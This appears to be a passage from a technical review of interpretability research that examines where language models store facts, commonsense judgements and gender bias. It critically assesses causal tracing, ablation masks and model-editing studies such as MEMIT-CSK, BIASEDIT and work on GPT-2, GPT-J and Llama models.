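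Other models and relations showed a similar pattern, with some exceptions. In Gemma-2-27B, the target drops ranged from 10% to 93%, so some selections had little effect. Restoring the components for a fill-in-the-blank question about official languages also recovered 45% of the accuracy on open questions, which suggests that the two formats share some components.

Elhelo and colleagues summarise this overlap with an entanglement score. A score of 0 means that ablation removes the target answer completely and affects nothing else. The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model must produce the answer and 0.21 for formats that offer it. True/false had the highest average, at 0.25, while multiple choice, at 0.15, was much closer to open questions, at 0.12. The score also rises when ablation fails to remove the target, so it doesn't measure shared storage alone.

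### Whether the search could create the separation

Elhelo and colleagues conclude from these results that models keep a separate encoding of a fact for each format. But the search favours components that affect only one format. If 1,000 neurons helped produce "Paris" in every format and another 20 helped only in open questions, selecting the 1,000 would damage answers in the other formats, which the specificity term penalises. The search would therefore tend to choose the 20, and it could find a similar small set for each format even if most of the storage were shared.

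Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store would be detectable, because ablating it would damage the fact in every format. This holds only if the mask includes the store, which the training discourages. Their argument does rule out the simpler explanation that the masks only captured the machinery for answering multiple-choice questions, since other facts in the same format survived the ablation.

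Large drops in accuracy are also inconclusive, because an answer may need both shared and format-specific components, and removing either could cause the drop. The sufficiency test has the same limitation as causal tracing, since a restored value can carry information that an earlier, shared part of the model supplied.

Elhelo and colleagues tested the masks on wordings and facts held out of training, so the masks had not simply been fitted to particular prompts. They also retrained the masks without a rule that had prevented two formats from selecting the same component. The masks for different formats still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. But the retraining kept the specificity term, which still discouraged the selection of shared components.

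It is also unclear how much two masks for the same fact in the same format would overlap. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), which introduced the mask method they adapted, searched for the same knowledge from three random starting points, and on average only about 3.7% of the selected weights were common to all three results. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 5% overlap between formats, because that study masked individual weights and compared three masks at once. Still, if repeated searches for the same knowledge can differ this much, the 5% overlap is weak evidence of separate storage.

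Many different selections may meet the same criteria. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found 3,209 valid circuits in a small part of a toy network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues more generally that subnetworks found by using learned masks directly as ablations are unlikely to be faithful to the model's mechanism, because they would probably fail if the masked parameters were only partly removed.

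Several controls would make the result easier to interpret. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search within one format while excluding the components already found. If the second search succeeded, the first set would be one of several. Removing the specificity term would show how many components different formats share when nothing penalises sharing. Researchers could also run the same search on a network with random weights, as *Break It Down* (2023) did for its masks, to see what the training procedure can produce without learned knowledge.

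### What step-by-step reasoning adds

Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the masks behaved as expected when the model reasoned step by step before answering. For facts about which country a landmark is in, ablating a format's own components in Gemma-2-9B reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% on direct answers but by only 12% to 30% with reasoning. They suggest that, when reasoning, the model retrieves the fact through components associated with other formats.

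To check this, they ablated the components for other formats and, for each fact, recorded the result of the most harmful ablation. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, while accuracy with reasoning fell by 11% to 31%. These results fit their explanation, but the training protected only direct answers, so the larger losses with reasoning could also mean that the masks are less specific outside their training conditions. Either way, a method that removes a fact from direct answers may leave it available through reasoning.

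### Neurons that change with the wording

Even a change of wording within one format can change which components a search finds. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B for knowledge neurons, separately for each wording of a fact. Their dataset had 27,610 facts, with several wordings for each relation. Their consistency score divides the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for any wording. If the searches for three wordings found 20 different neurons, and only 2 of those neurons were found for more than one wording, the score would be 0.1.

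With a cut-off of 0.1, three search methods all classed 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B as inconsistent, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. All three are variants of integrated gradients, so their results are not fully independent. The original search for knowledge neurons also filtered out neurons specific to a few wordings. A low score may therefore mean that the search found many of these wording-specific neurons, rather than that the model stored the fact several times.

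Erasing the neurons had similarly narrow effects on inconsistent facts. In LLaMA3-8B, zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording of these facts had a success score of 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on others. For the remaining facts, the scores were 0.28 on the same wording and 0.30 on others. Erasing all the neurons found for any wording raised the score on other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

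Chen and colleagues propose query localisation, the idea that neurons belong to a particular question rather than to a fact, and that attention helps select them. When they suppressed strong attention scores, the neurons found for the current wording became less active, while those found for other wordings changed little. Query localisation describes these results well, but the neurons it identifies could help process the question without storing the fact.

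*Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar rewriting test on GPT-J, using five wordings of each of 1,000 facts from CounterFact. It compared the neurons, layers and circuits that three methods found for each pair of wordings. The highest average overlap for any method was 37.3%. The introduction attributes this figure to causal tracing, but the detailed results attribute it to knowledge neurons and give 32.7% for layers and 7.2% for circuits.

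Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts can't be localised, but these percentages don't justify such a strong conclusion. Two random choices of three layers from GPT-J's 28 would overlap by about 11% on average, so 32.7% is well above chance. The measure also ignores how close the selected layers are to each other. If tracing selected layers 14 to 16 for one wording and 17 to 19 for another, the overlap would be zero even though both sets are in the middle of the network.

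They also compared the located neurons with random ones. Setting the located neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer in 72.4% of cases, but setting the same number of random neurons to zero lowered it in 82.6%. Doubling the values raised the probability in 85.1% of cases for the located neurons and 72.3% for the random ones. These figures measure how often the probability moved in the expected direction, not how far, so the located neurons could still have had larger effects. But because random neurons often produced the expected change too, such a change is weak evidence that a search has found the right neurons.

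Changes in form can also affect circuits for tasks that require no encyclopedic facts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. The circuits found for the two variants each worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Just one of them did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. One task required Qwen2.5-7B to recall an item from a list, and the variants changed which item. A circuit found for the first item scored 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour.

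Multiple-choice questions also require the model to match its answer to an option label. *Query Circuits* (2025) warns that how an experimenter corrupts the question affects what the resulting circuit does. One form of corruption mainly identifies connections that match labels rather than those that retrieve facts. A study that moved from completion to multiple choice could therefore find new components even if the model recalls the fact in the same way.

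The main studies of format and rewording still use triples, and the mask experiments include only facts that the model knows well. They don't show how much the location of a commonsense judgement or a stereotype changes with the question. The change could be larger than it is for triples, because rewording can also change which answers are plausible. Researchers need to know how far the location moves when only the wording or format changes before they attribute a new location to a new kind of knowledge. This is a reason to vary the kind of knowledge and the wording or format in the same experiment.

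## Commonsense judgements

Gupta and colleagues (2023) ran the closest commonsense equivalent of the tracing and editing experiments on relation triples. They had GPT-2 judge complete statements, such as "People eat bread", as true or false, because prompts such as "People eat" have many correct endings.

### What counts as plausible

In these tests, a statement counts as true if it is plausible, even if it describes something unusual. In *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018) give the example of a man swallowing a paintball. Texts hardly ever mention this, but it is physically possible, unlike swallowing a desk. They created PEP3k, one of the two datasets that Gupta and colleagues used. It combines 150 verbs and 450 nouns for concrete things into 3,062 statements, half of them plausible. Five crowdworkers judged each statement, and they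 were unanimous on 90% of those in the final dataset. The other dataset, 20Q, has 5,096 statements from games of Twenty Questions, such as "Sunglasses block sun".

Using only two labels is a simplification. *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (Porada, Suleman and colleagues, 2021) treats plausibility as a matter of degree, and *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) has models rank answers instead of sorting them into two classes. People also disagree about borderline cases. In data analysed in *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 53% of participants considered it possible to stay awake for five days.

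The probability a model gives a sentence is a poor substitute for a commonsense judgement, because people rarely write down the obvious. Porada and colleagues point out that a text is more likely to mention a person dying than a person breathing.

### Tracing before and after fine-tuning

In the true/false format, the subject, verb and object all come before the answer, so Gupta and colleagues could run causal tracing with noise on any of the three. In triple completion, the object is not in the prompt, so the results for facts include no effect at the object to compare with.

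Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL judged 51.3% of the PEP3k validation statements and 51.9% of those from 20Q correctly, which is close to chance, and tracing showed no clear pattern. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,225 labelled PEP3k statements, which raised accuracy to 77.1%, and separately on 2,006 from 20Q, which raised it to about 74%. Tracing the fine-tuned models showed large indirect effects in early layers at the word that had received the noise. Holding MLP outputs at their corrupted values clearly reduced these effects, as it had for facts.

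The table shows the layers with the largest effects on PEP3k.

| Word with noise | GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 5 |
| Verb | 4 | 5 |
| Object | 12 | 12 |

For facts, the effect in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 15, so the commonsense peak is much earlier for subjects and verbs but only slightly earlier for objects.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tracing gives strong results only if the model does the task well. This makes sense, because adding noise to one word changes little if a model answers "true" to almost any statement. They traced only statements that the model had judged correctly, but at 51% accuracy many of those judgements would be lucky guesses. The result without fine-tuning is therefore little evidence about whether GPT-2 XL has commonsense knowledge or where it stores it.

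A model may need to perform above chance before tracing works, but further gains in accuracy need not make the effects stronger. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL again on the PEP3k statements it had got wrong, its F1 score rose from 77.1 to 90.2, but the tracing effects stayed about the same. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it nearly equals the percentage of correct judgements.

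### Repairing wrong judgements

Gupta and colleagues next used MEMIT to correct the statements that the fine-tuned models still got wrong. The version for facts edits at the last token of the subject. Their adapted version, MEMIT-CSK, also tries the verb and the object, and it searches more groups of layers. In GPT-2 XL, the version for facts reached an F1 score of 90.5 on the PEP3k validation set, and MEMIT-CSK reached 95.1. On 20Q, the scores were 90.3 and 92.3.

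The table gives the F1 scores for MEMIT-CSK in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues chose the layers and other settings on the validation set, then reused them on the larger edit set.

| Dataset | Edited word | Layers | Validation set | Edit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | None | | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| PEP3k | Subject | 1 to 5 | 90.5 | 84.7 |
| PEP3k | Verb | 6 to 8 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| PEP3k | Object | 3 to 5 | 94.4 | 86.7 |
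| 20Q | None | | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| 20Q | Subject | 2 to 6 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| 20Q | Verb | 3 to 7 | 82.6 | 79.0 |
| 20Q | Object | 1 to 3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

The gain from 90.5 to 95.1 amounts to 14 of 306 statements, and the settings were tuned on those same statements. The edit set is a fairer test of the settings, although the method still used the right label for every statement it repaired. Editing the verb remained clearly best on PEP3k. On 20Q, editing the verb was worst, and the best word to edit changed from the subject on the validation set to the object on the edit set. Therefore, no single word position is best to edit for commonsense judgements in general.

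Tracing was also an imperfect guide to which layers to edit. For objects in PEP3k, the effect peaked at layer 12, but the best edit changed layers 3 to 5. Gupta and colleagues had added early layers to the search because the effect had a smaller peak there.

MEMIT-CSK spoiled far fewer right judgements than fine-tuning did. With settings carried over from the validation set, fine-tuning corrected 98.9% of the wrong judgements in the PEP3k edit set but spoiled 55.3% of the right ones. Editing the verb with MEMIT-CSK corrected 88.3% and spoiled 7.0%.

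Gupta and colleagues built a probe set to test whether the repairs carried over to related statements. They took 265 PEP3k and 381 20Q statements that both models had got wrong and had GPT-3 write variations on each. A model that learns to accept "Soil absorbs oil" should also accept the paraphrase "Dirt soaks up oil" and the reasoning step "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". Its judgement of "Soil absorbs fire" should not change. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

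| Dataset | Update | Statements corrected | Paraphrases correct | Reasoning steps correct | Unrelated judgements unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | None | 0% | 33.6% | 31.1% | 100% |
| PEP3k | Subject edit | 72.1% | 47.9% | 35.9% | 72.7% |
| PEP3k | Verb edit | 87.9% | 37.4% | 31.1% | 58.2% |
| PEP3k | Fine-tuning, fixed length | 99.6% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 25.9% |
| 20Q | None | 0% | 33.7% | 39.4% | 100% |
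| 20Q | Subject edit | 61.9% | 51.8% | 37.9% | 79.1% |
| 20Q | Object edit | 72.2% | 47.9% | 41.9% | 84.3% |

The verb edit, which had been the best on PEP3k, improved results on paraphrases by less than four percentage points and did not improve results on reasoning steps. Random answers would be right about half the time. The edit also changed around 42% of the judgements that should have stayed the same.

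MEMIT ties the new answer to the vector at the edited word, so replacing that word weakens the edit, which helps explain the weak transfer. After verb edits, the model was right on 71.1% of PEP3k statements with a synonym for the object but only 34.5% of those with a synonym for the verb. The edit seems to correct the model's judgement of a particular wording more than it teaches the model the underlying fact.

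Some failures may be reasonable answers, because GPT-3 wrote the variations and Gupta and colleagues checked the quality of only some of them. For example, the model is supposed to accept the reasoning step "Inanimate objects cannot make noise" as true.

### Three explanations for the early layers

Gupta and colleagues conclude that early MLP layers play a strong causal role in commonsense judgements. GPT-2 may store commonsense knowledge in earlier layers than facts, but the fine-tuning or the true/false format could also explain the result. The table below compares the conditions in GPT-2 XL.

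| Content | Format | Fine-tuned for the task | Largest tracing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Completion | No | Layer 15 |
| Commonsense | True/false | No | No clear pattern |
| Commonsense | True/false | Yes | Layers 5 to 12, depending on the word |
| Facts | True/false | Yes | Not tested |

The design varies only fine-tuning and keeps the content and format the same, so it can show that fine-tuning matters but not why. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-2 XL to express knowledge it already had, or it may have taught the model which words tend to appear in plausible statements. The second possibility is realistic because PEP3k draws on only 600 words, many of which must recur in the training and test statements. A model could learn, for example, that statements with "tree" or "house" as the subject are rarely plausible, which would produce an effect at the subject.

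Porada and colleagues avoided training on human plausibility labels partly because supervised models often learn correlations specific to one dataset. Even their own model, fine-tuned on events from Wikipedia, classified "a person breathes" as plausible but not "a dentist breathes".

Changing a model's weights can also produce a tracing effect at one word. After the verb edits to PEP3k statements, the tracing effect at the verb reached 0.468, compared with 0.200 in the model given a second round of fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues see this as support for the link between tracing and editing. But the edit had written the new answer into the layers at the verb, so an effect there would be expected wherever the original judgement came from.

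The design can't separate the effect of content from that of format because it lacks the last condition in the table, in which a fine-tuned model judges facts as true or false. If facts also produced early peaks in that condition, the format or the fine-tuning would be a better explanation than a separate location for commonsense knowledge. If the peak for facts were in the middle layers, that would suggest that GPT-2 stores commonsense knowledge in earlier layers than facts.

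Word length may also account for part of the shift, though Gupta and colleagues didn't test this. "The Space Needle" has several tokens, so restoring one of them in the first layers leaves the others noisy. A word like "tree" is usually a single token, and restoring it after the first layer removes almost all the noise. Short words would therefore make the measured effect appear in earlier layers even if the model used the same layers for both kinds of knowledge.

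### Newer models without fine-tuning

Larger models can distinguish plausible from implausible events without fine-tuning. Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with ice and one about chilling it with fire, and subtracted the model's hidden state at the final full stop of one sentence from that of the other. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then classified new pairs by which sentence's hidden state lay further along it.

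In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat comparing the sentences' probabilities. It worked less well in smaller models, including GPT-2 XL, so fine-tuning may have had to add more to GPT-2 XL than it would to a larger model. In the larger models, nonsense such as chilling a drink "using yesterday" could be detected in earlier layers than the difference between improbable and impossible events. The layer at which plausibility appears thus depends on how fine the distinction is, so there is unlikely to be a single layer for commonsense.

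Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, returned to completion and found a way to handle many right answers. They compared prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or event. Instead of choosing one correct noun, they averaged over 400 to 450 nouns of each kind:

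$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{logit}(a \mid x) - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \text{logit}(i \mid x)$$

Here *A* is the set of nouns for people and *I* is the set of inanimate nouns. A positive score means the model favours nouns for people. The same approach could compare foods with other objects after "People eat". But it tests only for a broad category, so "farmer" counts as much as "engineer" when the sentence is about who inspects a bridge.

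GPT-2 Small and three newer models (from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families) got both prompts right in 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, where guessing would get 25%. Punzo and colleagues searched for circuits using only pairs that the model got right by a clear margin, so, like Gupta and colleagues, they learned little about cases where the model fails.

MLP layers were the most important components, especially the first one. That layer seemed to prepare information about the verb, while later MLP layers contributed more directly to the choice between a person and a thing. Early MLP layers can therefore matter for commonsense judgements even when the model isn't fine-tuned or asked a true/false question. This only weakly supports the idea that early layers store commonsense knowledge, since circuits for many unrelated tasks also include every MLP layer.

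The circuits were also partly specific to the test. Most still worked when Punzo and colleagues changed either the prompts or the type of noun. When they changed both, the circuits produced the right category in only 5% to 52% of cases, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

### Answers in free text

Much commonsense knowledge doesn't fit into a three-word statement. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) introduced a dataset of 15,600 longer items, based on a database of everyday events and their causes and effects. In one item, someone is about to get married, and the recorded answer for what the person wants as a result is "live happily ever after".

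The researchers adapted causal tracing by adding noise to the description of the event. After each restoration, GPT-4 and Llama 3 rated how similar the model's answer was to the recorded one. This allows for different wordings, but a sensible answer such as "go on a honeymoon" could still score poorly. Across 2,300 items, MLP effects were mainly in the early and middle layers, while attention effects were spread over most layers. The researchers conclude that commonsense knowledge is more dispersed than factual knowledge.

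They checked this by comparing the hidden states before and after each layer, which is less convincing. They take a similarity near zero to mean that the layer contributes a lot in one passage, and that it contributes little in another. Changing from short answers to whole phrases could also make the effects look more spread out, because a phrase draws on more information than a single word.

The editing results give little support to the claim about attention. In GPT-J, a method that chose three layers for each item and edited both MLP and attention weights scored 60.3 for producing the new answer, compared with 45.6 for MEMIT. The score was still 58.5 without the attention edits but fell to 18.8 without the MLP edits, close to the unedited model's 14.5. Editing MLP weights was therefore much more effective than editing attention weights, though this doesn't establish that the MLP weights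 had stored the original knowledge.

### Reasoning through a question

Models that write out their reasoning can combine several pieces of knowledge before they answer. *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Gemma2-9B and Llama2-7B without fine-tuning them. It used 1,000 questions from each of three commonsense datasets and traced each final answer back to the words that had influenced it.

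They describe three phases in how a model answers whether Harry Potter can book a flight on a real airline. When the model reads his name, attention and MLP layers add associations such as "wizard" and "fictional". As it writes its explanation, attention retrieves several of these and MLP layers favour the relevant one, "fictional". Attention then carries the result to the conclusion, where MLP layers strengthen the final "no".

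The main evidence comes from ablation. Switching off the ten most important attention heads lowered the probability of the relevant word or the answer by 30% to 60%, while switching off random heads lowered it by at most 2%. Switching off one late MLP layer in Gemma (layer 37 of 42) lowered the probability of the relevant word by 42%.

These late layers don't contradict the early effects in GPT-2, because Wang, Wan and colleagues looked for the point at which an answer becomes readable as a word, whereas Gupta and colleagues restored information at the words of the statement. The phases resemble the recall of triples partly because the main dataset, StrategyQA, asks about named subjects such as Harry Potter and The Hague. The first phase was less prominent in the other two datasets, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA.

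Errors usually came from retrieving a wrong or irrelevant fact rather than from missing knowledge. This happened in 74% of Gemma's 167 failures on StrategyQA training questions, and the right fact was typically among the model's top five candidates. For example, a question about Persephone advising a landscape architect required her connection with vegetation, but the model described her as the goddess of the underworld.

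Knowledge can also be present in the hidden states without affecting the answer. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. A simple classifier predicted from the hidden states whether such a requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B.

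Li and colleagues then replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from a prompt that mentioned the requirement. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600, but in GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect. They changed only one layer, so a broader replacement might have worked in GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier may also have relied on differences in wording, because it learned to separate the original scenarios from versions rewritten to remove the requirement.

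## Social bias

Experiments on social bias trace a model's preference, because there is no right answer to restore. Some compare "she" with "he" after an occupation, and others compare two sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype.

### Tracing a preference

This kind of experiment is older than the tracing of facts. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, give an example in which "The nurse said that" leads to "he" with a probability of 3.1% and to "she" with 22.4%. They measure bias as the probability of the anti-stereotyped pronoun divided by that of the stereotyped one:

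$$y = \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

A value of 1 would mean no preference. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect of one neuron or attention head, they keep the word "nurse" but give that component the value it has in the "man" prompt:

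$$\text{IE} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse, component from man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

If changing one head raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used causal tracing as for facts, but replaced the probability of the correct object with the gap between the pronouns:

$$\text{IE} = |P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|_{\text{restored}} - |P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})|_{\text{noised}}$$

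The absolute value does not show the direction of the preference. Suppose noise reduces "she" to 10% and raises "he" to 8%, a gap of 2 points. If restoring a state then produces 18% for "she" and 4% for "he", the indirect effect is 12 points. If those two probabilities are swapped, the effect is still 12 points, although the model then prefers "he".

A signed measure avoids this problem. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, use

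$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{noised}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{noised}}}$$

where *D* is the preference for the stereotyped version. With "she" minus "he" as *D*, the first state in the example would score 0.69 and the second −0.92.

Yahia and colleagues calculate *D* from the log-probabilities of whole sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". This extends the method beyond pronouns, but a model may assign "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" whatever the country. Adding noise to "Italy" should leave this general preference in place, so subtracting the noised value removes much of it.

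The usual stereotype score has no such correction. It is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so an unbiased model should score 50%. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *BIASEDIT* that Llama3-8B had a gender score of 72.3% before any editing. When they replaced the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words with synonyms from a dictionary database, the unedited model scored 45.4%. Some of those synonyms may fit the sentences badly, but the score depends on the choice of words.

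A preference for one pronoun can also be correct. "She" after "the actress" follows from the meaning of the word, which *GKnow* (2026) calls factual gender, as opposed to the stereotypical gender of "nurse". Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, separated the two with human ratings of occupation words:

$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

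Here $x_s$ is the stereotypical rating and $x_f$ the factual one, each from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard" has a stereotypical rating of 0.6 and a factual rating of 0. In LLaMA 7B, $a_s$ was 0.235, $a_f$ was 0.320 and *b* was 0.072, so the formula predicts that "he" is about 21 percentage points more probable than "she" after a prompt about a lifeguard. Limisiewicz and colleagues refitted the formula after each restoration, which separates effects on stereotypes from effects on factual gender. Replacing "nurse" with "man" can't separate them, because "man" is male by definition.

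### Reported locations

Two other studies focused on attention. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, searched GPT-2 small for attention heads that bring gender information to the end of the prompt. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, used questions that compare two people, such as whether a grandson or his grandfather was uncomfortable using a phone. They ranked layers by how strongly the last token attended to the person the model favoured.

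| Study | Models | Prompts | Components examined | Measure | Reported location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, heads | GPT-2 family | Sentences linking a pronoun to one of two occupations | Attention from the last word | Ratio of two continuations | Middle layers, mainly 4 and 5 of 12 in GPT-2 small |
| Vig and colleagues, neurons | GPT-2 family | "The nurse said that" and similar | Neurons at the occupation | Ratio of pronouns | Word embeddings and first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle |
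| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | "The nurse said that" and similar | Heads at the last word; one of three methods also covered MLP layers | Ratio or difference of pronouns | Heads mostly in the last four layers |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA 7B (32 layers) | Prompts about occupations | Mainly MLP outputs, at all positions | "He" minus "she", split by ratings | MLP layers 0–5 at the occupation and 18–25 at the last word |
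| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Generated sentences about occupations | Hidden states, MLP and attention outputs | Absolute gap between pronouns | Lower MLP layers at the occupation, upper attention layers at the last word |
| Adiga and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 | Questions comparing two people | Attention scores at the last token | Attention to the favoured person | Around the last third of layers |
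| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) | Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences | Hidden states, MLP and attention outputs | Absolute gap in log-probability | Lower MLP layers at the word for the group, upper layers just before the stereotyped word |

### How the search affects the location

The studies disagree partly because they examined different components. Adiga and colleagues looked only at attention scores, so they could not have found an effect in MLP layers. Two of the three searches by Chintam and colleagues had the same restriction. They argue that attention heads are worth studying because information about the occupation can reach the last word only through attention. That is a good reason to look for the heads that carry that information, but it doesn't show which components associated "nurse" with women in the first place.

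The position examined matters even more. Effects at the occupation tend to be early, because a late layer there can affect the answer only if attention in a still later layer reads from that position. Effects at the last word tend to be late, because information about the occupation has to reach that position first. Limisiewicz and colleagues used the same measure at both positions and found early effects at the occupation and late effects at the last word. Xu and colleagues found a similar division. Comparing results at the same position therefore removes most of the apparent conflict between "early" and "late" effects.

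The results of the two studies of heads in GPT-2 small still differ, since one implicates the middle layers and the other the last four. Chintam and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming". Here "she" already has a gender, and the heads have to connect it to an occupation. In Chintam and colleagues' prompt "The nurse said that", the heads have to bring the gender to the last word. This explanation is plausible, but the interventions also differed. Vig and colleagues changed where the heads attended, while Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs.

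The effects in the earliest layers are partly unavoidable. Vig and colleagues used only single-token occupations, so replacing the whole input vector of "nurse" with that of "man" would turn one prompt into the other. A strong effect in the word embeddings shows that the occupation matters, which the experimenter already knew. Restoring MLP outputs is more informative, because an MLP output contains only what that layer adds.

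### Results of editing the located layers

If a layer located by a search matters for bias in general, changing it should also reduce bias on tests not used in the search. Studies commonly use three datasets: WinoBias, which has sentences with two occupations and a pronoun; StereoSet, which has sentences with stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless completions; and CrowS-Pairs, which has pairs of more and less stereotyped sentences. The studies score WinoBias differently, so WinoBias figures can be compared only within a study.

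Cai and colleagues adapted MEMIT to make "he" and "she" equally probable after 299 occupations. They edited six lower MLP layers, then repeated the edit in six middle and six upper layers. The table shows the average gap between the pronouns in percentage points. WinoGender resembles WinoBias, and the Professions dataset contains prompts such as "The nurse said that".

| Model | Edited layers | WinoGender | WinoBias | Professions |
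|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28 layers) | None | 12.3 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| GPT-J | 3–8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-J | 13–18 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-J | 21–26 | 21.0 | 28.1 | 23.1 |
| Llama-7B (32 layers) | None | 11.3 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-7B | 3–8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama-7B | 13–18 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Llama-7B | 25–30 | 15.6 | 21.4 | 18.0 |

The lower layers were clearly the best place for this edit. The edit changed none of GPT-J's scores on seven tests of language and reasoning by more than one point. Fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced GPT-J's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 69.1% to 42.9%.

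The comparison is unfair to the upper layers because the method calculates each edit at the occupation, and a change there in layers 21 to 26 of GPT-J has very few later attention layers to carry it to the end of the prompt. The poor results therefore don't rule out a role for upper layers at the last word. The Professions test also uses the occupations that the edit targeted, so it provides little evidence about new ones.

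Limisiewicz and colleagues edited upper layers and calculated the edit from each prompt's last token. They chose upper layers over early ones because the upper ones seemed to carry less information about factual gender. In LLaMA 7B, editing MLP layers 21 to 29 reduced the influence of stereotypes on pronouns from 0.235 to −0.005 for occupations not used in the edit. On WinoBias, the model's advantage on sentences that match a stereotype fell from 40.3 to 31.5 percentage points. On StereoSet, the gender score fell only from 71.9% to 69.3%.

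Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose moderately, from 26.1 to 28.9. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights lowered the StereoSet score further, to 62.9%, but nearly doubled perplexity, to 51.1. In the 65-billion-parameter model, the layer edit lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 73.9% to 67.7%. Limisiewicz and colleagues did not compare their layers with early or random ones, so the improvement is weak evidence for their choice of layers.

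Chintam and colleagues did include random attention heads. They fine-tuned different parts of GPT-2 small on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the average percentage change from the original model over five runs. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Fine-tuned part | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads found with a learned mask | +4.8 | +0.9 | −17.5 |
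| Ten heads with the largest indirect effects | +3.5 | +1.4 | −16.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | +1.9 | −17.0 |
| All attention in the last four layers | −0.2 | +4.2 | −12.6 |
| Whole model | −1.4 | +4.6 | −44.2 |

On CrowS-Pairs, fine-tuning the located heads worked better than fine-tuning random ones. On WinoBias, random heads did at least as well, and neither set produced a statistically significant improvement. The located heads therefore seem to matter for some expressions of gender bias but not for all. Fine-tuning either set raised perplexity by about the same amount, so choosing the heads carefully preserved language ability no better than choosing them at random.

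*BIASEDIT* gives the clearest mismatch between tracing and editing. Xu and colleagues traced bias in GPT-2 medium to lower MLP layers, but their best edits to that model changed the last three. They trained small networks to produce the weight changes. Editing the first three layers damaged language ability more, and the difference was especially large in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. In GPT-2 medium, the StereoSet gender score fell from 65.6% to 49.4%, while the rate at which the model preferred meaningful completions to meaningless ones fell by 8.8 percentage points.

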